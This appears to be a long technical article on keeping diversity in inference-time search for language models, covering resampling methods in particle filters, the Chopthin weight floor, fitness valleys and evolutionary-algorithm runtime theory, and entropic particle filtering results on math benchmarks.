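When the four openings are weighted in proportion to their scores, their expected numbers of copies are 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Systematic resampling then always keeps the top scorer and lowers the chance of losing the sound opening from 52% to 40%. With exponential weights, it lowers that chance from 41% to 19%.

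With systematic resampling, if the weights are equal, every candidate gets exactly one copy and no lineage disappears, however many rounds follow. Nearly equal weights are almost as safe. If half of 16 candidates have weights 5% above average and half 5% below, systematic resampling loses 0.4 candidates per round on average, while multinomial resampling loses 5.7.

*Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any given weights, systematic resampling and similar methods never bring lineages together faster on average than multinomial resampling. It also proves that the family trees still approach Kingman's coalescent, except in special cases such as constant weights. Drawing candidates more evenly therefore slows the loss of lineages but doesn't stop it. It also does little for candidates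 with very low weights, since one expected to get 0.05 copies on average disappears 95% of the time under either method.

### What effective sample size leaves out

Resampling less often also reduces drift. Without any resampling, no lineage disappears, but nearly all the weight ends up on a few candidates. Many filters therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of candidates. Such a filter never resamples when the weights are equal, so pure drift can't occur.

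The effective sample size doesn't show how many lineages are left. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for multinomial resampling. The measure depends only on the weights, and multinomial resampling gives every copy a weight of 1/N. The effective sample size therefore returns to its maximum, N, after every redraw, even if all N candidates are copies of the same candidate.

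The expected number of surviving lineages is the sum, over all lineages, of 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ, where w is a lineage's total weight and N is the number of draws. Suppose one of 16 lineages has 85% of the weight and the others have 1% each. Redrawing 16 candidates raises the effective sample size from 1.4 to 16, but only about 3.2 lineages remain on average. An engineer who monitors only the effective sample size would therefore miss the loss of lineages.

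A filter can easily count lineages directly by giving each starting candidate a label that its copies inherit. It can also store the family tree in little memory. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes how removing dead branches and merging nodes with a single child keeps the tree to at most twice as many nodes as candidates.

### Chopthin and the weight floor

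Ahmadi and colleagues replace multinomial resampling with Chopthin, a method that Gandy and Lau published in 2016. Chopthin doesn't make the weights equal. It only prevents any weight from being more than a fixed multiple of another, here about 5.8, and the candidates take their unequal weights into the next round. The method calculates a threshold and treats each candidate according to its weight:

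- A candidate below the threshold survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the threshold. If it survives, its weight rises to the threshold.
- A candidate between the threshold and about 2.9 times the threshold continues unchanged.
- A heavier candidate splits into copies that share its weight.

The threshold is set so that the expected total is N. With a maximum ratio of 5.8, the effective sample size after resampling is always at least N/2, so it can't be below the level that triggered the redraw. If no weight is more than about 2.9 times another, Chopthin changes nothing. The four openings meet this condition, since the largest weight, 0.7, is 2.3 times the smallest, 0.3, so all four would survive.

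An earlier paper, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), shows why a light candidate is at least as likely to survive as it would be under systematic resampling. The N returned weights add up to 1 and none is below the threshold, so the threshold can't exceed 1/N. A light candidate of weight w therefore survives with probability at least Nw, which is its probability of surviving systematic resampling.

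Chopthin alone can't save a candidate whose weight has almost vanished. This often happens when the weight is a product over many tokens, because a few improbable words can make it thousands of times smaller than the largest. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, the filter therefore also raises any weight below 1/N of the largest to that level before each possible redraw.

The experiments used two diffusion language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, which start with every token hidden and fill in several positions at a time. Each of 16 candidates filled in 256 tokens in eight blocks and never revised a token, and the filter could resample after each block. The weights came from either the model's confidence in its chosen tokens or an external process reward model for mathematics. The researchers tested the confidence weights on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks, and the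 reward-model weights on the mathematics only. In each of these twelve settings, they compared the new method with multinomial resampling and kept everything else the same.

The share of problems with at least one correct candidate in the final pool rose in all twelve settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in eleven of them. With LLaDA-1.5 and the internal score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average number of surviving lineages rose from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 16, and the share of problems with a correct candidate rose from 90.8% to 94.2%. Dream-7B gained more because it had lost more lineages under multinomial resampling, which left it with an average of 1.06 on the same problems. Drift alone would take about 30 rounds to reduce the number that far, so very uneven weights must have caused most of the loss.

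### Smaller gains in final answers

A correct candidate in the pool improves the final answer only if the system selects it. When the same reward model picked the final answer from both pools, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 18.3 points in eleven of the twelve settings and fell by 1.0 point in the twelfth. Only six of the twelve confidence intervals excluded zero, and none of those six were for settings with external scores. With a process reward model already guiding the search, the pools contained a correct candidate 1.8 to 5.0 points more often, but the effect on final answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

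Other ways of choosing sometimes did worse with the more varied pool. When Dream-7B picked the GSM8K answer it was most confident in, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.6%. This drop is unsurprising, since the floor exists to preserve candidates in which the model has little confidence. Majority-vote accuracy on those problems also fell, from 77.7% to 72.9%.

The earlier Chopthin paper found a similar pattern with three ordinary left-to-right language models. Compared with systematic resampling, Chopthin without a floor raised the share of problems with a correct candidate in 13 of 15 settings. When a majority vote chose the answer for both methods, accuracy rose in nine settings, stayed the same in two and fell in four. In one setting, filtering brought no benefit. Qwen3-4B solved 82.0% of a set of mathematics problems with a single unfiltered answer, compared with 79.0% for the standard filter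 and 81.8% for Chopthin with majority voting.

The floor also introduces a bias. Multinomial resampling and Chopthin are unbiased, which means that each candidate's copies have, on average, the same total weight as the candidate had before. The floor gives low scorers more weight than their scores justify, so averages over the pool no longer estimate what the original weights were meant to estimate. With 16 candidates, it can shift up to 48% of the total weight at one step. In the LLaDA-1.5 runs on GSM8K, candidates at the floor had only 5.7% of the weight on average, so the actual shift was much smaller. The bias matters little for a system that needs one correct answer and has a good final scorer, but it matters more for a system that uses the weights to estimate an average or draw a representative sample.

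### Harmful and useful drift

Drift is harmful when it deletes a lineage that would have succeeded, and useful when it saves a low scorer that later turns out to be right. Multinomial resampling exposes the four openings to both effects, while systematic resampling protects the top scorer and still gives the sound opening a chance. Its remaining randomness is unavoidable, because a candidate due 0.6 copies must get either none or one.

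To find correct answers that had survived by luck, Ahmadi and colleagues traced the correct answers in their GSM8K runs back to their starting candidates. They calculated the probability that a multinomial draw would have deleted each of those lineages at each redraw, then took the highest probability for each problem. With LLaDA-1.5 and multinomial resampling, the median was 0.63, so correct lineages had often survived against the odds. With Chopthin and the floor, the median was 0.78, and the highest probability exceeded 0.5 on 87% of the problems with a correct candidate. These figures describe only the correct lineage most at risk on each problem, and others may have been safe. They still show that a low weight partway through was weak evidence of a wrong answer, as one would expect if early scores are overconfident.

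A comparison of six methods helps separate the two kinds of drift. All six used LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K with the internal score.

| Resampling method | Lineages left, of 16 | Candidates lost per redraw | Problems with a correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 9.1 | 90.8% |
| Multinomial with floor | 6.3 | 8.5 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.0 | 90.8% |
| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 7.0 | 93.6% |
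| Chopthin | 7.5 | 5.4 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin with floor | 10.0 | 3.6 | 94.2% |

Systematic resampling saved about one candidate per redraw, so most losses came from low weights rather than unlucky draws. It also left the share of problems with a correct candidate unchanged. Adding the floor to multinomial resampling preserved almost the same number of lineages as systematic resampling, yet 1.7% more of the problems, about 22, ended with a correct candidate. The likely reason is that systematic resampling mostly protects candidates with average or high weights, which tend to have correct rivals already, while the floor protects candidates with scores so low that they were nearly eliminated.

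The experiments did not include the simplest way to keep all 16 lineages, which is to draw 16 independent answers and never resample. That comparison matters because accuracy on the harder mathematics problems kept rising as the researchers raised the floor from 1/32 to 1/16 and then to 1/8 of the largest weight. With a floor of about 1/5.8, the effective sample size can no longer fall below half the number of candidates, so the filter never resamples and becomes best-of-16. The best setting, 1/8, was already close to that point, so the gain may come largely from selecting less during the search.

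## Fitness valleys and how populations cross them

Keeping more lineages alive doesn't help if every small change to the best candidate makes it worse. Suppose a language model is improving a program that stores dates as text. Storing them as numbers would be faster, but that requires changing both the function that writes dates and the function that reads them, and changing only one breaks the program. Say the current program scores 0.80 on a test, a version with either change alone scores 0.50, and a version with both scores 0.90. A filter that keeps only the highest scorers discards every version with only one change, so the program reaches 0.90 only if the model makes both changes at once.

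### Peaks, valleys and single steps

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible candidate and specifies which candidates are neighbours, meaning one change apart. A local peak is a candidate with no fitter neighbour. The date program is on a local peak if no other single change improves it. The landscape metaphor comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who saw evolution as the problem of how a species gets from lower to higher peaks (Dang and Lehre, 2026, *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*).

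The two date changes are an example of sign epistasis, which Ochs and Desai define as several mutations being neutral or harmful individually but beneficial in combination. A population that acquires such mutations one at a time has to cross a fitness valley, or a plateau if the intermediates are no worse than the starting point.

In *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017) define a valley's length as the number of single changes between two peaks and its depth as the drop in fitness to the lowest point between them. The date valley has a length of 2 and a depth of 0.30.

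For a filter, a valley's length and effective depth both depend partly on the method. The length depends on what the model can change in one step. If it often rewrites both functions together, the old and new programs are neighbours and there is no valley. The effective depth depends on the strength of selection, so milder selection makes a valley shallower but does not shorten it. With exponential weights and β = 1, a half-changed program leaves 26% fewer copies than the current one, and with β = 10 it leaves 95% fewer.

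### Drifting across and tunnelling through

In an asexual population, each individual has a single parent, so one lineage has to acquire all the changes in turn. Beam search, particle filtering and any evolutionary search that never merges two candidates are asexual in this sense. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* (Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor, 2018) describes two known ways for such a population to cross a valley.

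In sequential fixation, the intermediate takes over the population by drift, and the better type then arises from it. This works only in small populations with shallow valleys. Doubling the intermediate's fitness disadvantage from 5% to 10% in a population of 50 makes this takeover about 70 times less likely, by the fixation formula.

In stochastic tunnelling, a lineage of intermediates stays rare but produces the better type before dying out, and the better type then takes over. If the intermediate's handicap is δ, a new intermediate and its descendants total about 1/δ individuals on average. Each mutates to the better type with probability μ, and a new mutant of that type, with advantage s, escapes early extinction with probability about 2s. The chance that a new intermediate leads to success is therefore about 2μs/δ. Doubling the depth of the valley halves this chance, a much smaller reduction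 than under sequential fixation.

Van Egeren and colleagues found another route in simulations of 100 cells, where the intermediate had a 5% handicap. Genetically identical cells can differ in fitness, and their descendants can inherit some of these differences. An intermediate that arises in an unusually fit cell can take over despite its handicap. This sped up valley crossing only when the differences lasted for more than about ten generations. Similarly, a half-finished change to a program could survive if the program was otherwise unusually good and its descendants kept those other good qualities.

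### A quick gain or a higher peak

Crossing a valley usually competes with changes that help immediately. In the date example, caching the parsed dates might raise the score from 0.80 to 0.82 but tie the program to the text format. Ochs and Desai studied this competition in a population that starts with a single type. It can acquire either an uphill mutation with advantage s_u or an intermediate mutation with handicap δ. A second mutation can turn the intermediate into a double mutant with a larger advantage, s_v. They assume that combining the two paths is very harmful, so either the uphill type or the double mutant eventually takes over.

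In a small population, only one type is usually present at a time. The probability of crossing the valley is then

1 / [1 + (π_u/π_i) × (μ_u/μ_i) × (1 + μ_iπ_b/(μ_vπ_v))]

Each μ is a mutation rate and each π is a fixation probability. The subscript u stands for the uphill mutation, i for the intermediate, b for the return from the intermediate to the starting type, and v for the step from the intermediate to the double mutant. As the population grows, π_i falls towards zero much faster than π_u, so the probability of crossing falls.

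In a very large population, uphill mutants and intermediates are always present in predictable numbers, and only the arrival of a successful double mutant depends on luck. The probability of crossing becomes 1 − exp(−2NΓ), where N is the population size. For a fairly deep valley, Γ is approximately

Γ = μ_i × μ_v × s_v × [ln(s_u/μ_u) − s_u/δ] / (s_u × δ)

Between these extremes, the population crosses the valley by tunnelling, and the outcome depends on whether the first successful uphill mutant arises before the first successful double mutant.

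For a numerical case, let the uphill advantage be 1%, the handicap of the intermediate 5% and the advantage of the double mutant 7%. Uphill mutations occur once in 200,000 births, and each of the two steps across the valley once in 20,000. The formulas then give these results:

| Population size | Chance of crossing the valley | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | sequential fixation |
| 50 | 14% | sequential fixation |
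| 1,000 | 7% | tunnelling |
| 10,000 | 10% | tunnelling |
| 100,000 | 43% | tunnelling |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | tunnelling from a steady supply of intermediates |

The population of 10 usually crosses the valley because drift nearly cancels the 5% handicap and intermediates arise ten times as often as uphill mutants. With 1,000 individuals, drift is too weak to carry the intermediate to fixation. A new intermediate leads to success only 0.014% of the time, compared with 2% for a new uphill mutant. Even though intermediates arise more often, successful uphill mutants are therefore about 14 times as frequent as successful intermediates.

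With a million individuals, about 1,000 intermediates are present at any time, and they produce a successful double mutant about every 140 generations. The uphill type takes about 760 generations to reach half the population, long enough for a double mutant to appear and overtake it.

Ochs and Desai ran 1,000 Wright–Fisher simulations for each combination of settings, each until one of the two types had taken over. They found the same pattern, with populations of intermediate size the greediest, taking the immediate gain even when it led to a dead end. In very large populations, details such as Nµ mattered little, and over a wide range of settings NΓ alone reliably predicted the probability of crossing. They also cite simulations by Szendro and colleagues on an experimentally measured fitness landscape, where the outcome of evolution became more predictable and then less predictable as population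 size increased. This is consistent with populations of intermediate size being the greediest.

The small population in the table has a high chance of crossing, but by the same formulas, a population of 10 takes about 48,000 generations on average to settle on either type, far more rounds than any filter of AI outputs runs. The population sizes in the table don't apply to AI either, because a language model proposes useful changes much more often than once in 20,000 attempts, and more frequent mutations shift the whole pattern towards smaller populations.

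Weaker selection can also make crossing more likely. Halving all three fitness differences, as halving β would roughly do, raises the chance of crossing in the population of 1,000 from 7% to 12%. The expression 2μs/δ stays the same because the advantage and the handicap both halve, but the uphill mutant is half as likely to survive. The drawback is again delay, because successful uphill mutants take twice as long to appear.

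Milder selection helps less when the valley is longer. Ochs and Desai extended their large-population formula by adding another harmful intermediate to both paths. With the rates used here, the population would have to be 1,000 times larger to have the same chance of reaching the higher peak.

### Algorithms that never accept a worse state

Computer scientists have proved how long simple evolutionary algorithms take to cross valleys. The candidates are usually strings of n bits, and the running time is the expected number of strings the algorithm scores before it finds the best one. One of the simplest algorithms, the (1+1) EA, keeps a single string. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. It is elitist, meaning it never gives up its best candidate for a worse one.

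The standard easy problem, OneMax, scores a string of n bits by its number of ones. CLIFF does the same up to n − d ones, but above that it subtracts d − ½ from the score. With n = 100 and d = 3, a string with 97 ones scores 97, one with 98 scores 95.5, one with 99 scores 96.5, and the best string, with 100 ones, scores 97.5.

At 97 ones, the (1+1) EA can improve only by flipping all three remaining zeros and no other bits, which happens about once in 2.7 million attempts. With d = 4, it must flip four zeros at once, which happens about once in 260 million attempts. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015) proved in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* that the algorithm's expected time is of order nᵈ for every d from 2 to n/2.

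The theorem is about blind mutation. A language model that changes the function for writing dates will often change the function for reading them too, because its training data contains many programs in which the two match. The nᵈ result is therefore a poor estimate for familiar combinations of changes. It is more relevant to combinations the model is unlikely to propose, which may include the most original ones.

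### When accepting worse states helps

Accepting a worse state on CLIFF gives surprisingly little benefit. The Metropolis algorithm flips one random bit at a time, accepts every change that doesn't lower the score, and accepts a loss of x points with probability α⁻ˣ, where a larger α means stronger selection. In the example with 100 bits, it can move from 97 ones to 98 even though this lowers the score. But from there, only two of the 100 possible flips lead onward to 99 ones. The other 98 lead back to 97, and the algorithm always accepts them because they raise the score.

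*How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) analyses a more general CLIFF function, in which the drop and the distance to the optimum can vary separately. The paper proves that even with the best α, the Metropolis algorithm is slower than the (1+1) EA on most of these functions.

Paixão and colleagues obtained a modest gain with an algorithm based on population genetics. It keeps one string and accepts each change with the probability given by the fixation formula, so each step represents a mutation that spreads through a population or disappears. When d grows faster than log n and mutations can flip several bits, the algorithm crosses cliffs faster than the (1+1) EA by a factor exponential in d. The upper bound on its time is still nᵈ divided by this factor, so large cliffs remain impractical.

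The benefit is much larger on a valley that Oliveto and colleagues built as a narrow path. All strings off the path score extremely low, and on the path a single flip is as likely to lead forward as back. The (1+1) EA has to jump from the starting peak to the first point on the far slope that is at least as high as that peak. If that point is k steps away, the expected time is of order nᵏ, provided the whole valley is no longer than √n/4.

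For algorithms that accept worse states, the time to cross a valley depends mainly on its depth. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) restates the result that the Metropolis algorithm takes roughly n times α raised to a multiple of the depth, plus the time to climb the far slope. The result requires α to be large enough for the algorithm to climb both slopes reliably. A long, shallow valley is therefore easy for Metropolis but almost impossible for the (1+1) EA. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem is essentially one-dimensional and unlike most problems on bit strings.

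They found a less artificial case in the function DeceivingLeadingBlocks, which divides the string into pairs of bits and awards two points for each leading pair of ones. The next pair earns one point if it is 00 but nothing if it is 01 or 10, so every step from 00 to 11 crosses a valley of length 2 and depth 1. They proved that any algorithm that keeps one string, never accepts a worse one and treats all bit positions alike needs time of order n³ or more. The Metropolis algorithm needs only order n² if α is a constant above about 2.41.

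The same setting would work very badly on OneMax, which has no valleys. Doerr and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Metropolis solves OneMax in polynomial time only if α is at least of order n/log n. Near the optimum, almost every flip makes the string worse, so accepting even a small share of them undoes the progress. The best selection strength therefore depends on the landscape, which the person choosing the strength usually doesn't know.

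### Discarding parents, and selecting too weakly

Many evolutionary algorithms can accept worse states because they discard all the parents. In each round, μ parents produce λ offspring, and the best μ offspring become the next parents, even if they are worse than the old ones. The elitist version chooses the next parents from the old parents and offspring together.

In *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr (2021) compared discarding parents each generation with letting them compete against their offspring. He used jump functions, which assign a fitness to strings of n bits. Fitness rises with each added one until k zeros are left, then falls with each further one until the string is all ones, which has the highest fitness. He proved that discarding parents gives no advantage in running time, apart from minor terms, if the number of offspring λ is at least twice the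 number of parents μ, grows with n, and stays well below nᵏ⁻¹. The result holds for k up to n¹⁻ᵋ, for any constant ε above zero.

Jump functions are harder than CLIFF because fitness inside the valley rises towards the local peak. A string halfway across the valley of a jump function gains fitness by moving back, whereas on CLIFF it also gains fitness by moving forward. Doerr suspects that wide valleys like those in jump functions are closer to difficult real problems, but leaves the judgement to the reader.

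Giving up good strings can still help on jump functions if an algorithm does it in the right way. *Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models* (2015) compares the best possible algorithms that generate each string by mutating one earlier string without favouring any bit. If such an algorithm may keep only its best strings, its running time on jump functions grows faster than any polynomial once the jump grows with n. Without that restriction, polynomial time is possible even for extremely large jumps, though not by simply discarding the parents.

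Selection can also be too weak to make progress. Doerr cites Lehre's theorem about the version that discards parents and flips each bit with probability 1/n. If λ is below eμ (e is about 2.72) by any constant factor, the algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time on every function without an enormous number of best strings.

The threshold comes from copying errors. A mutation leaves a long string unchanged with probability 1/e, or about 37%. A parent with fewer than e offspring on average therefore leaves fewer than one exact copy, and the population loses good strings faster than selection can multiply them. Keeping 37% of the offspring selects about as strongly as best-of-4.

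Language models also make copying errors when they rewrite whole programs. If a rewrite preserves a program's good qualities only one time in five, the best program must produce more than five offspring per round to persist. A system that keeps the parents avoids this problem, but then it needs another way to cross valleys.

There is sometimes a useful range of selection strength between too weak and so strong that it imitates elitism. Jägersküpper and Storch studied a CLIFF function with the drop two-thirds of the way to the optimum. They proved that an algorithm that discards its single parent every round and produces about 5 ln n offspring needs time of at most order n²⁵, while its elitist counterpart almost certainly needs at least n to the power n/4. Wang and colleagues report that later work lowered the n²⁵ figure to about n⁴ for the best fixed number of offspring.

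Adjusting the number of offspring during the run works even better on CLIFF. *Hard Problems are Easier for Success-based Parameter Control* (2022) describes an algorithm that produces fewer offspring after an improvement and resets the number when it grows too large. The algorithm solves CLIFF in time of order n log n, because it can fall off the cliff just after a reset, while selection is weak, and then climb once selection is strong again.

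This success doesn't extend to all kinds of local peak. In *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms Are Slow on Multimodal Landscapes*, Lengler and Sturm (2024) proved that on a distorted version of OneMax, self-adjustment prevents the algorithm from leaving local peaks, while well-chosen fixed settings allow it to leave. Generating more offspring whenever improvement stops makes selection strongest when the algorithm needs to accept a worse candidate. Drawing more continuations in a stalled beam search may cause the same problem.

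### Are there real traps in many dimensions?

All these results assume that a search meets a valley, which may not happen often. A long text can change in thousands of ways, and it is on a local peak only if every one of those changes makes it worse. If fitness were completely random, a candidate with n neighbours would be a local peak with probability 1/(n + 1), which is about 5% for 20 neighbours and 0.1% for 1,000.

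Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) developed this objection in *The structure of genotype–phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*. They used computer models of how RNA and proteins fold, in which many sequences produce the same shape. A population can wander among these equivalent sequences without losing fitness, and so reach many more neighbours than a single sequence has. Even when they assigned fitness to the shapes at random, a path without valleys led from almost any shape to the fittest one. Programs are redundant in the same way, since many different programs do exactly the same thing.

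*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou et al., 2023) measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme in the presence of an antibiotic. It found 514 fitness peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest ones. It also found that chance had a large influence on which peak a population reached.

However, a path can exist and still be hard to find, because it may be too long. Oliveto and colleagues built their valleys on a known construction called a long k-path, a sequence of n-bit strings along which fitness can rise at every step. It can contain k × 2ⁿᐟᵏ − k + 1 strings. With n = 400 and k = 20, that is about 21 million steps, although no two strings differ in more than 400 bits. Shortcuts exist, but they require flipping at least 20 bits at once.

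Attractive side routes can be as great an obstacle as length. Paixão and colleagues studied a function called BALANCE, where each leading one in the first half of the string earns n points and each one in the second half earns a single point. Too many ones in the second half lead into a trap. From a typical start, a path through the first half leads uphill all the way to the optimum.

The (1+1) EA accepts every gain, however small, so it usually fills the second half and falls into the trap before it finishes the first half. Its expected time to find the optimum grows faster than any polynomial. With very weak selection, the algorithm based on the fixation formula accepts a gain with probability roughly proportional to its size. It rejects most of the small gains, so it makes the large ones first and almost always finds the optimum in polynomial time.

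Dang and Lehre's classification covers every function on bit strings. In their framework, every point has a reasonably short path to the optimum, though the path may pass through valleys. Difficulty depends on how rarely a random change lands in a deceptive region, and on how many neighbours of a point in a valley are also in the valley or better. If deceptive regions are common enough relative to such neighbours, the class contains functions on which every search algorithm needs exponential time.

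They also prove that when deceptive regions are rarer and valleys are well connected, suitably tuned algorithms that can lose their best candidate need only polynomial time. Elitist algorithms, which always keep their best candidate, need exponential time on some of the same functions. These results describe the worst case within each class, and many functions in a difficult class are easy.

An engineer can partly test whether an evolutionary search over AI outputs crosses fitness valleys by using its logs to trace the best final program back through its ancestors and check whether any scored lower than its parent. If such drops are common among winning programs, the search is crossing valleys, and a stricter filter would have deleted those lineages. If there are no drops, the landscape may be easy to climb, or the filter may have removed every lineage that entered a valley. Rerunning the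 search with milder selection would help distinguish these explanations.

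## Early discarding in beam search and particle filtering

A partial answer is in a valley when it would lead to a good answer but scores badly at some intermediate steps. For example, the opening 17 × 25 − 17 leads to 408, but its score may stay low until a later line makes the plan clear. A system that selects after every line can discard the opening before that line is written.

These valleys differ from biological ones in two ways. First, the model usually doesn't revise a line once it has written it, so a search that has dropped every copy of the sound opening can't recover it by altering the openings it kept. Second, the model's continuations are informed guesses, not random mutations. A biological lineage may take thousands of generations to acquire the mutation that takes it out of a valley, but a competent model will often write the line that raises a sound opening's score within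 a few steps, so the opening only has to survive a few rounds of selection.

### Two rounds with a low score

Suppose a particle filter has 16 candidates, 4 of them on the right path, and resamples all 16 after every line with probability proportional to their scores. For two rounds, the 4 score half as high as the others. (In Xu's example, the right first step scored 0.55 times as high as the wrong one.) Their expected share falls from 25% to 14% and then to 8%. Multinomial resampling loses all of them with probability 0.08 in the first round and 0.36 by the end of the second. If some survive and then score twice as high as the others, two more rounds can bring a share of 8% back to 25%, but the 36% of runs that have lost all of them cannot recover.

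If 12 of 16 candidates score higher than the 4 on the right path, a beam search that keeps the top 4 loses the right path in the first round. It would need a beam of at least 13 to keep even one of the candidates on that path. Best-of-16 would complete all 16 candidates.

The effective sample size barely changes while this happens. It is 15.1 out of 16 in the first round, so a filter that resamples only when this size falls below 8 would delete nothing in either round.

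The rule for turning scores into weights also matters. Golowich and colleagues divide each candidate's new score by its score one step earlier. A drop to half the usual score then halves the candidate's weight once, with no further penalty if the score stays low. The expected share of the right path stays at 14% in the second round, and the chance of losing it over both rounds is 21% rather than 36%. If the score recovers, the weight doubles. The filters in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* use the current score at every redraw, so they penalise the same weakness repeatedly.

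Valleys can exist even if the scorer makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can fail when every score is exactly the expected reward. For example, suppose one opening always leads to an answer with a reward of 0.5. Another leads to a perfect answer, with a reward of 1, one time in three and otherwise to an answer with a reward of 0. The exact scores are 0.5 and 0.33. If the model writes the first opening often enough, it fills the beam, however wide the beam is. Yet eight continuations of the second opening would include a perfect answer 96% of the time. Exact scores don't prevent this failure because they measure the average continuation, while the result of a search that returns its best find depends on how good the best continuations are.

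### Overconfident early scores

Real scorers tend to be too optimistic about unfinished work. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation* tested this on 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark. It used repeated sampling to estimate how often each 1,000-token partial solution would end correctly, and compared that rate with the score from a process reward model. The scores were consistently too high, and a second, weaker process reward model was even more overconfident.

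If every score were twice what it should be, weights proportional to the scores would stay the same, so optimism alone doesn't remove any candidates. The damage comes from large differences between scores early on, when the text contains little evidence of how it will end. The paper's measurements of the weights are therefore more informative. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the variance of an ordinary particle filter's weights rose rapidly within the first 50 steps, as a few candidates came to dominate. Some of those candidates may have deserved their lead, but the variance doesn't measure how many.

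The researchers also found that accuracy on AIME 2025 correlated positively with effective sample size across runs and budgets. Easy problems could produce this correlation even if variety doesn't improve accuracy, because most candidates on an easy problem are right and score about equally well, which raises both measures. Changing the filter and measuring the effect on accuracy is a better test of whether variety helps.

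### Flatter weights and a look ahead

To flatten the weights when the effective sample size falls to half the number of candidates or below, their modified filter, called entropic particle filtering, raises each weight to the power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. At step t of T, the temperature 1/β is

(N / effective sample size) × (1 − t/T)

The paper's example of a collapsing filter has four candidates, with weights of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Their effective sample size is 1.08, so the temperature at the start of a run is about 3.7, which changes the weights to 0.52, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.15.

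The printed formula conflicts with the text around it. According to the text, β approaches 1 by the end of the run, which would restore the ordinary weights. But in the formula, 1 − t/T approaches 0, so the temperature goes to 0, β goes to infinity, and the top scorer would receive all the weight. The pseudocode prevents this by keeping the temperature at or above 1. The conflict doesn't affect the experiments, because the method runs only in the first half of the steps, where 1 − t/T is at least ½. The other factor is at least 2 whenever the method is active, so the temperature can't fall below 1.

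A more serious limitation is that the method may not trigger when it is needed. In the example with 16 candidates, the effective sample size never comes near 8, so entropic filtering would leave the weights unchanged and the right path would be just as likely to disappear. The method helps when a few candidates are taking over, but not when the right path has a moderate, lasting disadvantage.

An optional second part adds look-ahead. Before a redraw, the model writes one further step for each candidate, the scorer rates it, and the filter multiplies the candidate's weight by that score, then discards the extra step. This helps if the valley ends within one step but can do harm if the valley is longer. In the first round of the example, it would multiply one low score by another and leave the right path with a quarter of the others' weight instead of half.

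The table shows the percentage of problems solved with two Qwen2.5 models, without look-ahead. DeepMath and OmniMath are harder problem sets than MATH500.

| Model and problems | Best-of-n | Beam search | Ordinary particle filter | Entropic particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 57.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| 1.5B, DeepMath | 20.3 | 21.1 | 22.7 | 25.0 |
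| 1.5B, OmniMath | 10.2 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 68.0 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 7B, DeepMath | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| 7B, OmniMath | 9.4 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10.9 |

Each row uses a random subset of 128 problems, so one problem changes the score by 0.8 points. The new filter's largest gain over ordinary filtering is eight problems, on MATH500 with the smaller model. With the larger model, it gains one problem on the same set. It gains nothing on GSM8K with either model, and on OmniMath it only ties with best-of-n for one model and with beam search for the other.

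The AIME results are also mixed. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 candidates, the 7B model solved 25.1% of the 2025 problems with entropic filtering, 19.8% with ordinary filtering and 16.2% with beam search. On the 2024 problems, ordinary filtering was slightly ahead of entropic filtering, at 21.6% against 21.0%. The paper concludes that entropic filtering's advantage is greatest with few candidates, but its AIME figures for the Qwen2.5 models show the opposite. For both models and both years, entropic filtering did better relative to ordinary filtering when the average gave more weight to large budgets, which is consistent with there being little variety to preserve among only two candidates.

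The best sign that the method keeps solutions that start slowly comes from varying the token limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.9% of the AIME 2025 problems with entropic filtering and 20.0% with ordinary filtering. With 12,000 tokens, it solved 38.9% and 26.6%, respectively. Ordinary filtering tended to converge on short answers, while entropic filtering also produced much longer ones, which can only help if the limit is high enough for the model to finish them.

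The comparison favors the new method in two ways. According to the pseudocode, the ordinary filter uses multinomial resampling and the entropic one uses systematic resampling, so some of the gain may come from reduced drift. Entropic filtering also takes longer. In the paper's timings with 32 candidates, it took 37% longer than ordinary filtering and 2.3 times as long as best-of-n. Look-ahead added just another 12%, because it runs only when the weights are already uneven. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model did about as well with 8 candidates and look-ahead as with 32 candidates and no look-ahead.

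### How many candidates a particle filter needs

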